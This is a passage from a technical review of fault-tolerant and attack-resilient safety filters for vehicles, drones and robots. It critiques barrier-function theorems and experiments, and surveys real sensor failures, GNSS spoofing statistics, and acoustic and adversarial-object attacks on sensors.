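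Let x be a position that moves at random, with no control and no preferred direction. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and h = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, and −h is never positive inside the safe set, so the condition holds. According to the theorem, x should then never become negative, but a random motion that starts at zero is negative half the time. The theorem is therefore false even when no sensor violates the fault model.

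The 2022 paper and the neural version of 2024 repeat the all-time claim. In the journal version of *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems under Faults and Attacks* (2025), Zhang, Li and Clark replace it with a bound for a mission of length T. For the simplest barriers, the probability of staying safe is at least

(1 − ε) × (h₀ / h_max) × e^(−h_max × T)

Here h₀ is the starting value of h after subtracting the margin for estimation error, and h_max is the largest value of h in the safe set. This formula also needs a correction, because measuring h in kilometres instead of metres makes h_max a thousand times smaller and the bound much higher for the same vehicle. The usual derivation has the rate constant λ of the CBF condition in the exponent instead of h_max. With λ = 1 per second, as in the paper, ε = 0.01 and h₀ at half of h_max, the corrected bound is 18 percent for a one-second mission and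 0.002 percent for a ten-second mission.

These are lower bounds, and a vehicle with little noise will usually do far better, but the theorem provides no useful assurance for a drive of ordinary length. In a linear system with noise that never stops, the condition on the filters' accuracy can also hold only for a limited mission, because the error of a Kalman filter eventually exceeds any fixed distance.

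### Learning the barrier function

Writing down a valid h by hand is difficult for complicated systems, so Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a neural network b(x) to serve as the barrier function. The set where b ≥ 0 must lie inside the original safe set, and at every estimate in this smaller set, at least one input must satisfy the constraints for all m patterns.

The training method divides the state space into cells of side L and picks a random point in each. The loss, which training reduces, penalises three kinds of point: unsafe points where b is positive, points near the boundary b = 0 where the computed input violates a constraint, and safe points where b is negative. Without the third penalty, the network could avoid the other two by classifying almost every point as unsafe. To evaluate the constraints at a point, the method solves a small quadratic program for the smallest input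 that meets all of them.

Training alone does not establish that b is valid. The proof by Zhang and colleagues requires a loss of exactly zero and a cell size that shrinks towards zero, because a finite set of points leaves gaps where a constraint can fail. In their spacecraft study, L is 1 and the training set has 4,096 points in six dimensions. The spacecraft must stay at least 0.25 from its target, so the forbidden sphere is much smaller than a cell. On average, only about four of the training points fall inside the sphere, and these cannot establish that b is negative throughout it. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless treat the falling loss as a sign that b is valid.

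Training also differs from use because the program tests the constraints of all patterns at the same estimate, whereas the estimates differ under attack. The theorem therefore needs one input that works for all estimates within θ of each other. Zhang and colleagues assume, as a separate condition, that such an input exists.

For polynomial barrier functions, the 2025 journal version gives a stronger check. It expresses a violation of the constraints as polynomial equations and inequalities, then searches for an algebraic identity that proves they have no common solution. If the search succeeds, the constraints hold at every state in the set, not just at sampled states. The method applies to linear systems with a constant-gain Kalman filter and, like the theorem, ignores input limits.

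### The robot and spacecraft studies

All four simulation studies add false values to one redundant position reading.

| Study | Attack | Baseline | Baseline result | Fault-tolerant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, Clark and colleagues | Constant error of 1 | CBF using all sensors | Entered the unsafe region | Stayed safe and reached its goal |
| Wheeled robot, Zhang, Li and Clark | Constant error of 2, starting at time 1 | Fault detector with a standard controller | Entered the unsafe region | Stayed safe and reached its goal |
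| Mobile robot, Zhang and colleagues | One false satellite coordinate | Neural CBF trained without faults | Hit a pedestrian | Avoided the pedestrian and stayed on the road |
| Spacecraft rendezvous, Zhang and colleagues | Random error averaging −1 | Neural CBF trained without faults | Left the permitted range of distances | Stayed within the range |

In both wheeled-robot studies, the robot had two sensors for each position coordinate, and the attack made it appear farther from the unsafe region than it was. The safe set extended only 0.05 to 0.1 beyond the line on which the robot started, so the error of 1 or 2 was at least ten times that distance. The 2025 comparison is the most informative because the baseline identified the faulty sensor but reacted too slowly to keep the robot safe. A fault-tolerant CBF satisfies the correct constraint from the start, so it does not need a diagnosis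 first.

The mobile robot moved at constant speed in a driving simulator and could only steer. It had to stay at least 0.2 from the pedestrian. Training with 32,768 points took about 10 minutes for this robot, and training for the spacecraft took about 24 minutes.

In every study, the list contains two sensors, each a duplicate of another sensor that the attacker cannot tamper with. A controller that ignored both listed sensors would therefore have been immune to the attack. The method beats a controller that treats every sensor as reliable, but the experiments do not test the harder case in which every sensor is on the list.

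The list for the mobile robot is also unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who spoofs one of two satellite receivers, but each pattern on the list covers only one coordinate. A spoofed receiver would normally report a wrong position in both coordinates, which no listed pattern covers. If each pattern instead covered both coordinates of one receiver, removing the sensors in two patterns would leave no position sensor, and the detectability condition would fail.

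The filters in the 2020 study may also have been less accurate than assumed. Clark and colleagues set the allowed estimation error δᵢ to 0.001, although the sensor noise had a standard deviation of about 0.03, and they report no check that the filters met this limit. A master's thesis with the same title (2020) adds a hardware test in which a small Turtlebot robot had to avoid obstacles.

### Two bad sensors and a list of single ones

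Return to the vehicle with three range sensors and a list of single-sensor patterns. The true gap is again 50 m, but now A and B both read 60 m and only C is correct. The six filters give these estimates:

| Ignored sensors | Readings used (m) | Estimate (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 50 | 55 | 5 |
| B | 60, 50 | 55 | 5 |
| C | 60, 60 | 60 | 10 |
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A and C | 60 | 60 | 10 |
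| B and C | 60 | 60 | 10 |

Only the first three filters contribute constraints, and all three estimate the gap incorrectly. The filter that ignores both A and B estimates it correctly, but the controller uses that filter only to compare the estimates for patterns A and B. Those estimates are both 55 m, so the controller makes no comparison.

As long as the brakes can satisfy all three constraints, the vehicle follows the strictest one and behaves as if the gap were 5 m longer than it is. With a very large λ and no error allowance, it drives at 20 m/s until the true gap is 35 m, then brakes fully and hits the obstacle at 7.1 m/s. An allowance of 5 m would prevent this collision, but not one caused by false readings with larger errors.

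The conflict step makes the outcome worse. At a true gap of 35 m, the estimates are 40, 40 and 45 m. If noise pushes the lower two slightly below 40 m, the brakes can no longer satisfy their constraints, and the controller checks for estimates to drop. The estimate that ignores A differs from the one that ignores C by 5 m, which exceeds the 4 m threshold. The filter that ignores both uses only B and gives 45 m, so the controller drops the estimate that ignores A. It drops the estimate that ignores B in the same way. This leaves only the estimate that ignores C, which is the worst of the three and read 60 m when the true gap was 50 m.

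The vehicle now appears to have 5 m to spare, so it releases the brakes. It doesn't brake fully until the true gap is 30 m, and it hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s (36 km/h). A larger threshold would not help. With θ at 12 m, step 2 drops nothing, but step 3 drops the estimates that fit their own readings worst. A and B agree perfectly, so the filter that uses those two fits best and is kept.

*Resilient CPS*, an overview on Hongchao Zhang's website, says the 2020 guarantee holds whenever at least one uncorrupted reading agrees with the true state. This overstates the guarantee, which fails in the example even though C is correct throughout. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) more accurately says that earlier methods cannot handle deceptive attacks that fit none of their assumed patterns.

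### Lengthening the list

If the designer had listed A and B together, the theorem would not apply. The list would be "A and B" and "C alone", because a pattern may contain working sensors and so "A and B" also covers a fault in A alone. Removing the sensors in both patterns would leave none, so the state would no longer be detectable. For example, if A and B read 60 m and C reads 50 m, either pattern could have produced the readings, and no calculation can determine which one did.

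Covering any s bad sensors out of q takes more sensors as well as more patterns. The list must contain every group of s sensors, and these groups overlap. The 2020 theorem does not allow overlap, but the neural version is stated without this restriction, and the argument for the conflict step does not use it. Removing two groups can remove 2s sensors, and the remaining q − 2s must still be enough to track the state. Tracking a single gap with two bad sensors therefore requires at least five sensors in total.

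The number of filters also grows quickly, because a list of m patterns needs m filters for the individual patterns and m(m − 1)/2 for the pairs. When patterns overlap, many pair filters ignore the same set of sensors, so the controller can share them.

| Sensors | Bad sensors allowed | Patterns | Filters | Filters after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 55 | 25 |
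| 8 | 2 | 28 | 406 | 154 |
| 12 | 3 | 220 | 24,310 | 2,431 |

A modern computer can run a few hundred small Kalman filters, so for many vehicles the additional sensors will cost more than the computation. These sensors also have to measure the right quantities. Five range sensors do not help if the attack is on a speed measurement and only two sensors measure speed.

A short list can still be better than covering every combination. The car with two inertial systems, a satellite receiver and a lidar has too few sensors to tolerate an arbitrary pair of bad ones. Its list of three patterns still covers a joint attack on the satellite receiver and the lidar, because it rules out other pairs, such as the satellite receiver and one inertial system. The designer must have a reason to rule them out, such as separate power supplies and no shared software, since a single real event can affect several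 sensors at once. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022) adapts the method to lidar and also has to make assumptions about the attack.

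## Safety when a limited number of sensors is compromised

A designer who does not know which sensors could fail together cannot rely on a list of fault patterns, but can still assume that at most s of the p sensors are compromised and that those sensors may report any values. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) develops this approach for linear systems. Later papers also assume that the attacker knows the true state and the defence.

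As with fault patterns, the assumption is that the attacker keeps to the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic because taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state, and an attacker has little reason to give up a sensor already captured. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives the same justification. The methods below can also work from a short window of recent readings. If the attacker moves from one sensor to another, both then count as compromised only while the window contains false readings from both. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) drops the assumption and allows attacks on a different set of sensors at every instant, up to all but one. The designer still has to know an upper limit on the number of sensors attacked at once.

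### Three range sensors and two values of s

In the earlier vehicle example, sensors A, B and C read 60, 60 and 50 m when the true gap is 50 m. If we ignore noise for now, all correct sensors give the same reading. If at most s of the three sensors are bad, at least 3 − s are correct, so a gap is plausible if at least 3 − s sensors report it.

With s = 1, the controller accepts a gap only if at least two sensors report it. Only 60 m qualifies, so the controller rejects C, the one sensor that is right. With s = 2, a single sensor is enough, so both 50 m and 60 m remain possible. The filter has to be safe at both, so it brakes for 50 m.

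| Readings of A, B, C (m) | Bad sensors | Plausible gaps, s = 1 (m) | Plausible gaps, s = 2 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 50 | A and B | 60 | 50, 60 |
| 60, 55, 50 | A and B | none | 50, 55, 60 |
| 50, 50, 20 | C | 50 | 20, 50 |

If the 10 m error persists and s = 1, the vehicle can hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s, as it did with the list of single-sensor patterns. In the second row, A and B are also both wrong, but they disagree with each other. No two sensors agree on the gap, which proves that more than one is bad.

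The last row shows the drawback of s = 2. The road is clear for 50 m, but one faulty sensor, C, reads 20 m, and the controller can't rule that reading out. Because 20 m is shorter than the stopping distance, no permitted braking satisfies the barrier condition at that gap. With s = 1, the controller would have ignored C and kept driving.

### Sparse observability

Because real sensors measure different things, the controller must account for which groups of sensors are enough to determine the state, not just how many readings match. A system is observable if its sensor readings over some period, together with the known inputs, determine the state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system r-sparse observable if it stays observable no matter which r sensors are removed.

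A system with many sensors can still have low sparse observability. A position sensor also reveals velocity, because the position changes over time, but recovering position from velocity requires knowing where the motion started. A vehicle with two position sensors and ten velocity sensors is therefore only 1-sparse observable, since the velocity sensors cannot locate it once both position sensors are removed.

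How much the controller can find out depends on how r compares with s:

| Redundancy of the system | States that remain plausible |
|---|---|
| 2s-sparse observable | Only the true state |
| s-sparse observable, but not 2s-sparse | A finite number, including the true state |
| Not s-sparse observable | Possibly infinitely many |

The number 2s arises because two states might each explain the readings under a different assumption about which s sensors are bad. The two sets of suspect sensors contain at most 2s sensors in total, and the readings from all the others fit both states. If the system is 2s-sparse observable, those other sensors determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

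The requirement cannot be weakened in general. Suppose that removing some 2s sensors leaves two states that produce the same readings on the remaining sensors. An attacker can then take over s of the 2s sensors and make them report what the wrong state would produce. The other s report correctly, so the readings fit both states equally well and the true state cannot be determined. Shoukry and Tabuada conclude that no method can guarantee recovery of the state once an attacker controls at least half of the sensors.

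The middle row of the table follows from a simpler counting argument. Under s-sparse observability, the readings from each group of p − s sensors fit at most one state, so the number of groups limits the number of possible states. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) examines systems with slightly more redundancy. In these systems, the controller can recover the true state unless the attacker makes at least p − s of the estimates from different sensor groups agree on the same wrong state. Independent faults would rarely do that, but a coordinated attack might.

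### A barrier condition for every plausible state

Most early work on this attack model aimed to recover the one true state, a task called secure state reconstruction. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, asked what a controller can do when several states remain. Their system is linear and moves in discrete steps, so that the next state is Ax + Bu. At each step the controller does the following:

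1. It collects the recent readings and inputs, covering at least as many steps as the state has components.
2. For every group of p − s sensors, it looks for a starting state that explains all of the group's readings. If there is none, it discards the group.
3. It uses the known inputs to calculate where each of these starting states would have led by now. The results are the plausible states.
4. It picks the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies h(Ax + Bu) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) at every plausible state x.

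The inequality in the last step is the discrete form of the CBF condition. It lets h shrink by at most a fraction γ per step, where γ is between 0 and 1. If no more than s sensors are bad, at least one group contains only good sensors, so the list includes the true state, and the chosen input is safe for that state.

Here, gap readings of 60 and 50 m contradict each other, so the controller drops the group. The Kalman filters of the pattern-based method would instead average the two readings into a gap of 55 m, which no sensor reported.

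Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle moving in two dimensions with eight sensors, two for each coordinate of its position and velocity. The attacker controlled one x-position sensor, one x-velocity sensor and one y-position sensor. Their false readings matched those of a vehicle that had started elsewhere and received the same commands, so they were consistent with the laws of motion. The controller found four plausible states. One was the true state, one was the false state created by the attacker, and the other two combined the true motion along one axis with the false motion along the other. The filter kept all four inside the safe set.

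### When no safe input exists

If the system is 2s-sparse observable and there is no noise, the filter's optimization always has a solution, because the true state is the only plausible one and h is a valid barrier there. If several states are plausible, the optimization may have no solution.

Suppose a drone has to stay between −3 and 3 m, and its plausible positions are −2.9 and 3.5 m. No command meets the requirements for both positions. If the drone is at 3.5 m, it has to move left by at least 0.5γ m in the next step to get back towards the allowed range, but if it is at −2.9 m, it may move left by at most 0.1γ m.

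For linear systems, Tan and colleagues give a condition that a designer can check in advance. Roughly, the safe set may only restrict quantities that the attacker cannot make ambiguous. When one of their vehicle's eight sensors is compromised, the two sensors for a position coordinate may disagree, and the controller cannot determine which is right. The remaining sensors always determine the velocity, however, so the condition allows a safe set that limits this vehicle's speed but not one that restricts its position.

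Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, extended the method to nonlinear systems, where the same limit applied. Their simulated wheeled robot measured its two position coordinates, its heading, and its distance and bearing from a fixed point. Any three of the five sensors determine the state, except when the robot stands still or moves exactly along one of the axes. For s = 2, this leaves a bounded set of possible states rather than a single one. With both position readings falsified, the robot left its permitted band under the original controller but stayed inside with the secure filter. The theorem for this case guarantees safety if the filter always finds an input, but doesn't guarantee that it will find one.

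### The cost of checking every group

The number of groups, p!/((p − s)! s!), equals the number of patterns in a complete list. For 30 sensors and s = 12, it is about 86 million. A cleverer search won't remove the problem in general. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proves that secure state reconstruction is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It is also hard, in a similar sense, to check how sparse observable a system is.

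Many systems have a structure that makes the task easier. Mao and colleagues split the motion of a linear system into modes, which evolve independently of each other. They calculate a mode's value separately from each sensor that can observe it, then take the majority value. If at most s sensors are compromised and at least 2s + 1 can observe each mode, the majority value is correct, because at least s + 1 of the calculated values are true.

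Under a more severe attack, the false value can win the vote. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* therefore keeps every value that gets enough votes. Suppose at least nine sensors observe each mode and five sensors are bad. The true value gets at least four votes, so the threshold is four. The five bad sensors can give four votes to at most one false value, so each mode has at most two candidates. The number of combinations can reach 16 with four modes and more than a million with 20.

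The paper's shortcut avoids checking every combination by taking, for each mode, the candidate that makes the barrier condition strictest and adding up these worst cases. Some of the resulting combinations could never occur, because they would require more than s bad sensors. In those cases the filter is more cautious than it needs to be, but it is still safe if a solution exists. In a simulation with 11 sensors, five of them bad, the shortcut kept an unstable system safe. It left a larger buffer than the exact method and changed the proposed input somewhat more. The simulation let the controller act directly on every component of the state so that the filter would always have a solution. The comparison therefore tests speed and caution, but not whether a solution exists.

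### The drone tests

Tan and colleagues allow for noise in their drone's sensors by counting a group of sensors as consistent if some state matches all its readings to within the noise bound d_max. If two range sensors read 59.5 and 60.5 m and d_max is 1 m, every gap from 59.5 to 60.5 m is plausible. Each plausible state therefore becomes a small region, and the filter subtracts a margin to cover the whole region, much as the measurement-robust filter does. The margin is larger for groups whose readings determine the state less precisely.

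The aircraft was a Holybro X500 quadrotor with two flight controllers, each with its own satellite receiver, motion sensor, magnetometer and barometer. The secure filter uses two copies of the Kalman-filter estimates of x- and y-position and x- and y-velocity. It treats each of these eight estimates as a sensor and allows for one of them to be compromised. In its linear model of the drone, velocity approaches the commanded velocity at a fixed rate. The autopilot handles the remaining dynamics.

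Each test had three phases. The drone first flew a square path with an ordinary safety filter. Then a program falsified one x-position reading. Finally, the secure filter took over while the attack continued. The drone had to stay within 6 m of the centre along each axis in simulation and within 3 m in flight.

| Attack on one x-position reading | Simulation, ordinary filter | Flight, ordinary filter |
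|---|---|---|
| Constant value (2 m in simulation, 2.5 m in flight) | Left the safe area | Left the safe area |
| Added noise (standard deviation 0.5 m, 0.75 m) | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |
| Scaled reading (0.2 times the true value, 0.25 times) | Left the safe area | Left the safe area |
| Shifted reading (0.5 m, 1.5 m) | Stayed inside | Left the safe area |

In every run where the drone had left the safe area, it returned once the secure filter was on. After the constant-value and scaling attacks, it also resumed its normal path. These attacks are easy to detect while the drone moves along the x-axis, because the false position changes at a different rate than the velocity readings indicate.

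A constant shift is harder to detect because the shifted readings still fit the drone's motion exactly. During the flight with a 1.5 m shift, the readings from a drone at 1.5 m were equally consistent with a position of 3 m, on the edge of the safe area. To be safe at both positions, the drone has to stay left of about 1.5 m, so it cannot reach the corners of its path at 2.8 m. Tan and colleagues do report that the drone flew conservatively on the right-hand side.

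The theorem behind these tests assumes that the filter's optimization always has a solution. Tan and colleagues write that this is hard to verify, and that some attacks put the system at risk whatever the controller does. The advance check from 2024 does not help here because the drone has to stay inside a fence and has only two readings of each position coordinate. When the filter finds no solution, the drone switches to a zero-velocity command. This is a sensible fallback for an aircraft that can hover, but the theorem does not cover it, and Tan and colleagues do not report how often the drone used it.

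The flights were also easier than a real attack. The second set of readings was an exact copy of the first controller's estimates, so without an attack the two sets never differed. The false values entered on the onboard computer, after the data had left the flight controller, so the autopilot that carried out the velocity commands still had clean estimates. A spoofed satellite signal could corrupt the autopilot's estimates too, and the drone might then drift while those estimates showed it hovering. Tan and colleagues call the duplicated signal a first step and list independent estimates and physical attacks as future work.

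A more basic problem is how the paper counts bad sensors. If an attacker corrupts one of the two Kalman filters, all four of its outputs can be wrong, and the paper would count these as four bad sensors. Setting s = 4 would not work, because the eight readings are not even 2-sparse observable, since removing both x-position readings leaves the x-position unknown. It would be better to treat each Kalman filter as a single sensor with four outputs. With s = 1, there would then be at most two regions of plausible states, one for each filter. The designer would have to know that the four outputs can fail together, which is the sort of knowledge that a fault-pattern list records.

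### Choosing s

A larger s covers more attacks, but it also lets fewer sensors restrict the vehicle. With identical sensors and no noise, the true gap stays plausible until s + 1 sensors are bad, while p − s bad sensors are enough to add a false gap. The table shows both numbers for a vehicle with five range sensors.

| s | Bad sensors needed to exclude the true gap | Bad sensors needed to add a false gap |
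|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |

With s = 4, an attacker can stop the vehicle by taking over one sensor and reporting an obstacle just ahead. The designer has to decide whether a missed obstacle or a needless stop is worse, since a needless stop can also be dangerous in fast traffic. With s = 5, every gap is plausible, including zero, so the vehicle cannot move.

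Setting s too low can also disable the safety filter. With s = 1 and two or three bad sensors out of five, no four sensors agree and no gap is plausible. A controller could treat this as an alarm, since it proves that the assumption is false. But the algorithm published for the drone only adds a constraint for each consistent group, so when there are none, the filter passes the proposed command through unchanged. The zero-velocity fallback does not activate, because an optimization without constraints always has a solution. The same thing can happen without an attack if the designer sets d_max too low. An implementation therefore needs a separate check for when no group is consistent.

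Readings can thus sometimes prove that s is too small, but they can never prove that it is large enough. For example, readings of 60, 60 and 50 m are consistent with s = 1, so a controller that assumes this value would not detect a second compromised sensor. The mathematics determines the largest s that the hardware can support and the drawbacks of each value. How many sensors an attacker can reach depends on factors outside the model, such as the attacker's equipment and what the sensors have in common. A designer may set s = 1 because the vehicle has only three range sensors, but an attacker may still be able to reach two of them.

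## Faults and attacks that reach several sensors at once

Two satellite receivers on one machine pick up the same radio signals at almost the same place, so a transmitter that misleads one will usually mislead the other. Tan and colleagues flew a drone with two satellite receivers, but their filter assumed that an attacker could falsify only one of the drone's eight position and velocity estimates. An attack that misled both receivers could make all eight wrong. Zhang and colleagues simulated a robot with two satellite receivers and spoofed only one of them.

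A common-cause failure occurs when a single event makes several sensors wrong at once. A limit on the number of bad sensors and a list of fault patterns are both assumptions about which sensors go wrong together. A common cause the designer overlooked can make either assumption false.

### Independent failures and shared causes

Suppose two sensors fail independently, each once in 10,000 hours on average. Each trip lasts an hour, and a failed sensor stays failed until a technician repairs it between trips. Each sensor has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during a trip, so the chance that both fail is one in 100 million.

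If a shared cause, such as a voltage spike in a common power supply, also disables both sensors once in 100,000 hours, joint failures become about a thousand times as frequent. In a fleet of 100,000 vehicles that each drive an hour a day, one vehicle a day then loses both sensors, instead of one every 1,000 days.

More reliable sensors hardly change this. If each one failed on its own only once in 100,000 hours, independent joint failures would become a hundred times rarer, but the shared cause would still disable both sensors once in 100,000 hours. Adding a third sensor of the same kind does not help either if the shared cause disables it too.

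The comparison depends on how close in time two failures must be to count as simultaneous. If nobody notices the first failure, a second sensor has more time to fail.

| Time between checks (hours) | Both sensors fail independently once in | Share of joint failures due to the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million hours | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 million hours | 99% |
| 100 | 1 million hours | 91% |
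| 1,000 | 110,000 hours | 52% |

Even with 1,000 hours between checks, the shared cause accounts for half of all joint failures. These rates describe accidents, not attacks.

### Satellite navigation on aircraft and ships

Interference with satellite navigation is the best-documented cause of faults in several sensors at once. Signals from GPS and similar systems are weak by the time they reach a receiver. Jamming drowns them out, so the receiver can't calculate a position. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the receiver calculates a wrong position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit.

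Aircraft lost the GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021 and a provisional 57.1 times per 1,000 in 2025, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association. The figures come from data that aircraft record automatically, so they do not depend on pilots filing reports.

Jamming normally affects both of an aircraft's GPS receivers at once, so the second adds little protection. If every GPS loss in 2025 had happened on a different flight, 5.7 percent of flights would have lost GPS. Two receivers that lost the signal independently at this rate would both lose it on only 0.3 percent of flights, whereas the real figure is probably much closer to 5.7 percent.

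The numbers for spoofing are less reliable. IATA (2025) counted 10,497 reports of spoofing between January 2023 and September 2024, or about 16 a day. According to the pilot-training company FlightSafety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put the worldwide average at 900 reports a day in June 2025. Spoofing did increase, but a difference this large probably also reflects different ways of counting. MiGFlug's *GPS Spoofing Up 193%* (2026), citing IATA's annual safety report, gives the rise between 2023 and 2025 as 193 percent, compared with 67 percent for jamming. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors had experienced suspected spoofing by March 2026.

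Spoofing incidents are difficult to count because a spoofed receiver appears to work. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, looks for aircraft whose broadcast positions imply an impossible speed. A false position that drifts slowly from the true one would pass this test, just as the constant shift in the drone experiments was consistent with the drone's motion.

A wrong position also affects systems that a designer might have counted as separate safeguards. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, so a wrong position can trigger a pull-up warning over flat land or prevent one in front of a mountain. The aircraft may also broadcast its false position to others. IATA also lists possible losses of the traffic collision avoidance system, the data link to air traffic control and the system that warns of a runway overrun. EASA warned in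 2024 that pilots had reacted to false pull-up warnings. Such warnings err on the side of caution, but a sudden climb in busy airspace is risky, and crews who get many false warnings may start to ignore real ones.

These effects can outlast the interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner flying at 800 km/h covers 400 km in that time. A fault model that lists each receiver as a separate fault pattern, or treats the terrain warning as independent of the navigation system, does not cover such a flight. Interference is also too frequent for a designer to dismiss as a remote possibility. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (Franklin, 2026), written for EASA in July 2026, calls jamming and spoofing "no longer isolated events". That month, EASA (2026) added standard radio phrases and new training requirements to its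 safety bulletin.

Interference with satellite navigation signals also disrupts maritime navigation, according to *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026). *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), by the research organisation C4ADS, identified 9,883 suspected cases of spoofing in Russia, Crimea and Syria, which affected 1,311 civilian vessels. A ship's tracking transmitter normally broadcasts the position given by its satellite receiver, so nearby ships can also receive the false position.

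### Ice, glare and fog

Weather can disable several redundant sensors at once. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flew through ice crystals over the Atlantic. Its computers could reject one speed probe that disagreed with the other two, but all three probes were of the same type and exposed to the same ice. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in their final report on flight 447 (2012) that the crystals had probably blocked the probes. The measured speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, but the crew's control inputs led to a stall. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

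Cameras can also fail together in glare, fog or dust. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that the conditions had impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

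More cameras would not necessarily help. Suppose the braking vehicle has five forward cameras and its controller can tolerate two faulty ones. A low sun dazzles all five, so none of them detects a stopped car. All five readings then indicate an empty road, so the controller finds a single plausible state, which is wrong, and nothing in the readings shows that more than two cameras have failed.

FSD is not known to use a filter of this kind, so the nine crashes do not test any of the theorems. They also cannot show how often cameras fail together. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for monthly mileage and for the time that passes between when an obscurant first appears, when the system recognizes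 it, when the alert is given and when the system disengages. Those intervals would show how long the system drives with impaired cameras before the driver finds out.

NHTSA estimates that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles. Just Auto reported that it became an engineering analysis in March 2026, a step the agency must complete before it can pursue a recall, and that NHTSA was examining six more crashes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline for eight of the questions in the July letter to 23 September. According to Tesla's own analysis, an update to the system that detects impaired cameras might have affected three of the nine crashes, but not the other six.

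### Sound and motion sensors

The evidence for attacks with sound comes from experiments, not recorded incidents. Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, survey attacks in which someone manipulates a sensor's physical surroundings to make it give false readings. Small gyroscopes are vulnerable to sound because they measure rotation through the movement of a tiny vibrating part. Sound at the part's natural frequency shakes it, and the sensor registers rotation that isn't happening.

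Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) tested 15 gyroscope models in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* and found that sound disturbed seven of them. They then attacked two drones that carried vulnerable models. In all 20 trials, one drone lost control and crashed shortly after the sound began. The loudspeaker was close to the sensor, so the experiment does not show that someone on the ground could bring down a passing drone.

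A second gyroscope of the same model is a poor safeguard because the two copies have nearly the same natural frequency, so the same sound can disturb both. If a designer picks one of the 15 models at random and installs two copies, the chance that both are vulnerable is 7/15, or 47 percent. If the designer picks two different models at random, the chance is 7/15 × 6/14, or 20 percent, and an attacker may need a different sound for each. The assumption that at most one sensor is bad is therefore much easier to justify with two different models.

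Yu and colleagues point out that algorithms for detecting attacks tend to assume that the system perceives the world accurately, or at least with bounded error. Signal injection undermines that assumption by corrupting the reading before any software processes it.

### Attacks on combined sensors

A single attack can defeat a camera and a lidar together, even though they work on different principles and a designer might list them as separate fault patterns. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered the shape of ordinary road objects, such as a traffic cone, so that perception software combining both sensors failed to detect them. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time across several kinds of object and several fusion algorithms. The researchers also 3D-printed an object and recorded it with a real camera and lidar. In simulation, a complete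 driving system hit the object in every run.

An altered object in the road affects both the camera and the lidar for as long as it lies there, while a laser aimed at the lidar affects only that sensor, and only while the attacker keeps it on target. With the altered object, the camera still takes a correct picture and the lidar still measures correct distances. The shared weakness is in the learned software that interprets their data, so a maintenance check of the hardware would not reveal it.

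*Drift with Devil* (2020), by Shen, Won and colleagues, examines a different failure, in software that locates a self-driving car by combining satellite positions, lidar and motion sensors. An attacker who spoofs only the satellite signal can corrupt the combined estimate, even though a limit of one bad sensor would seem to cover this attack. The software gives more weight to sources that appear less uncertain, so when the lidar's match with the map becomes less certain for a while, the false satellite position can gain enough weight to dominate the estimate. In tests using six recordings from real drives, without spoofing a moving car, two-minute attacks shifted the estimated position far enough to send the car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts.

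A single fused estimate has no protection against this attack. The method of Clark and colleagues runs a separate filter that ignores the satellite receiver, but that filter's error must still stay within the assumed bound. Here the filter would depend on the lidar just when the lidar is least certain. The attack compromises only the receiver and relies on an ordinary weakness in the lidar, but the guarantee also requires the uncompromised sensors to be as accurate as usual.

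### The record for road vehicles

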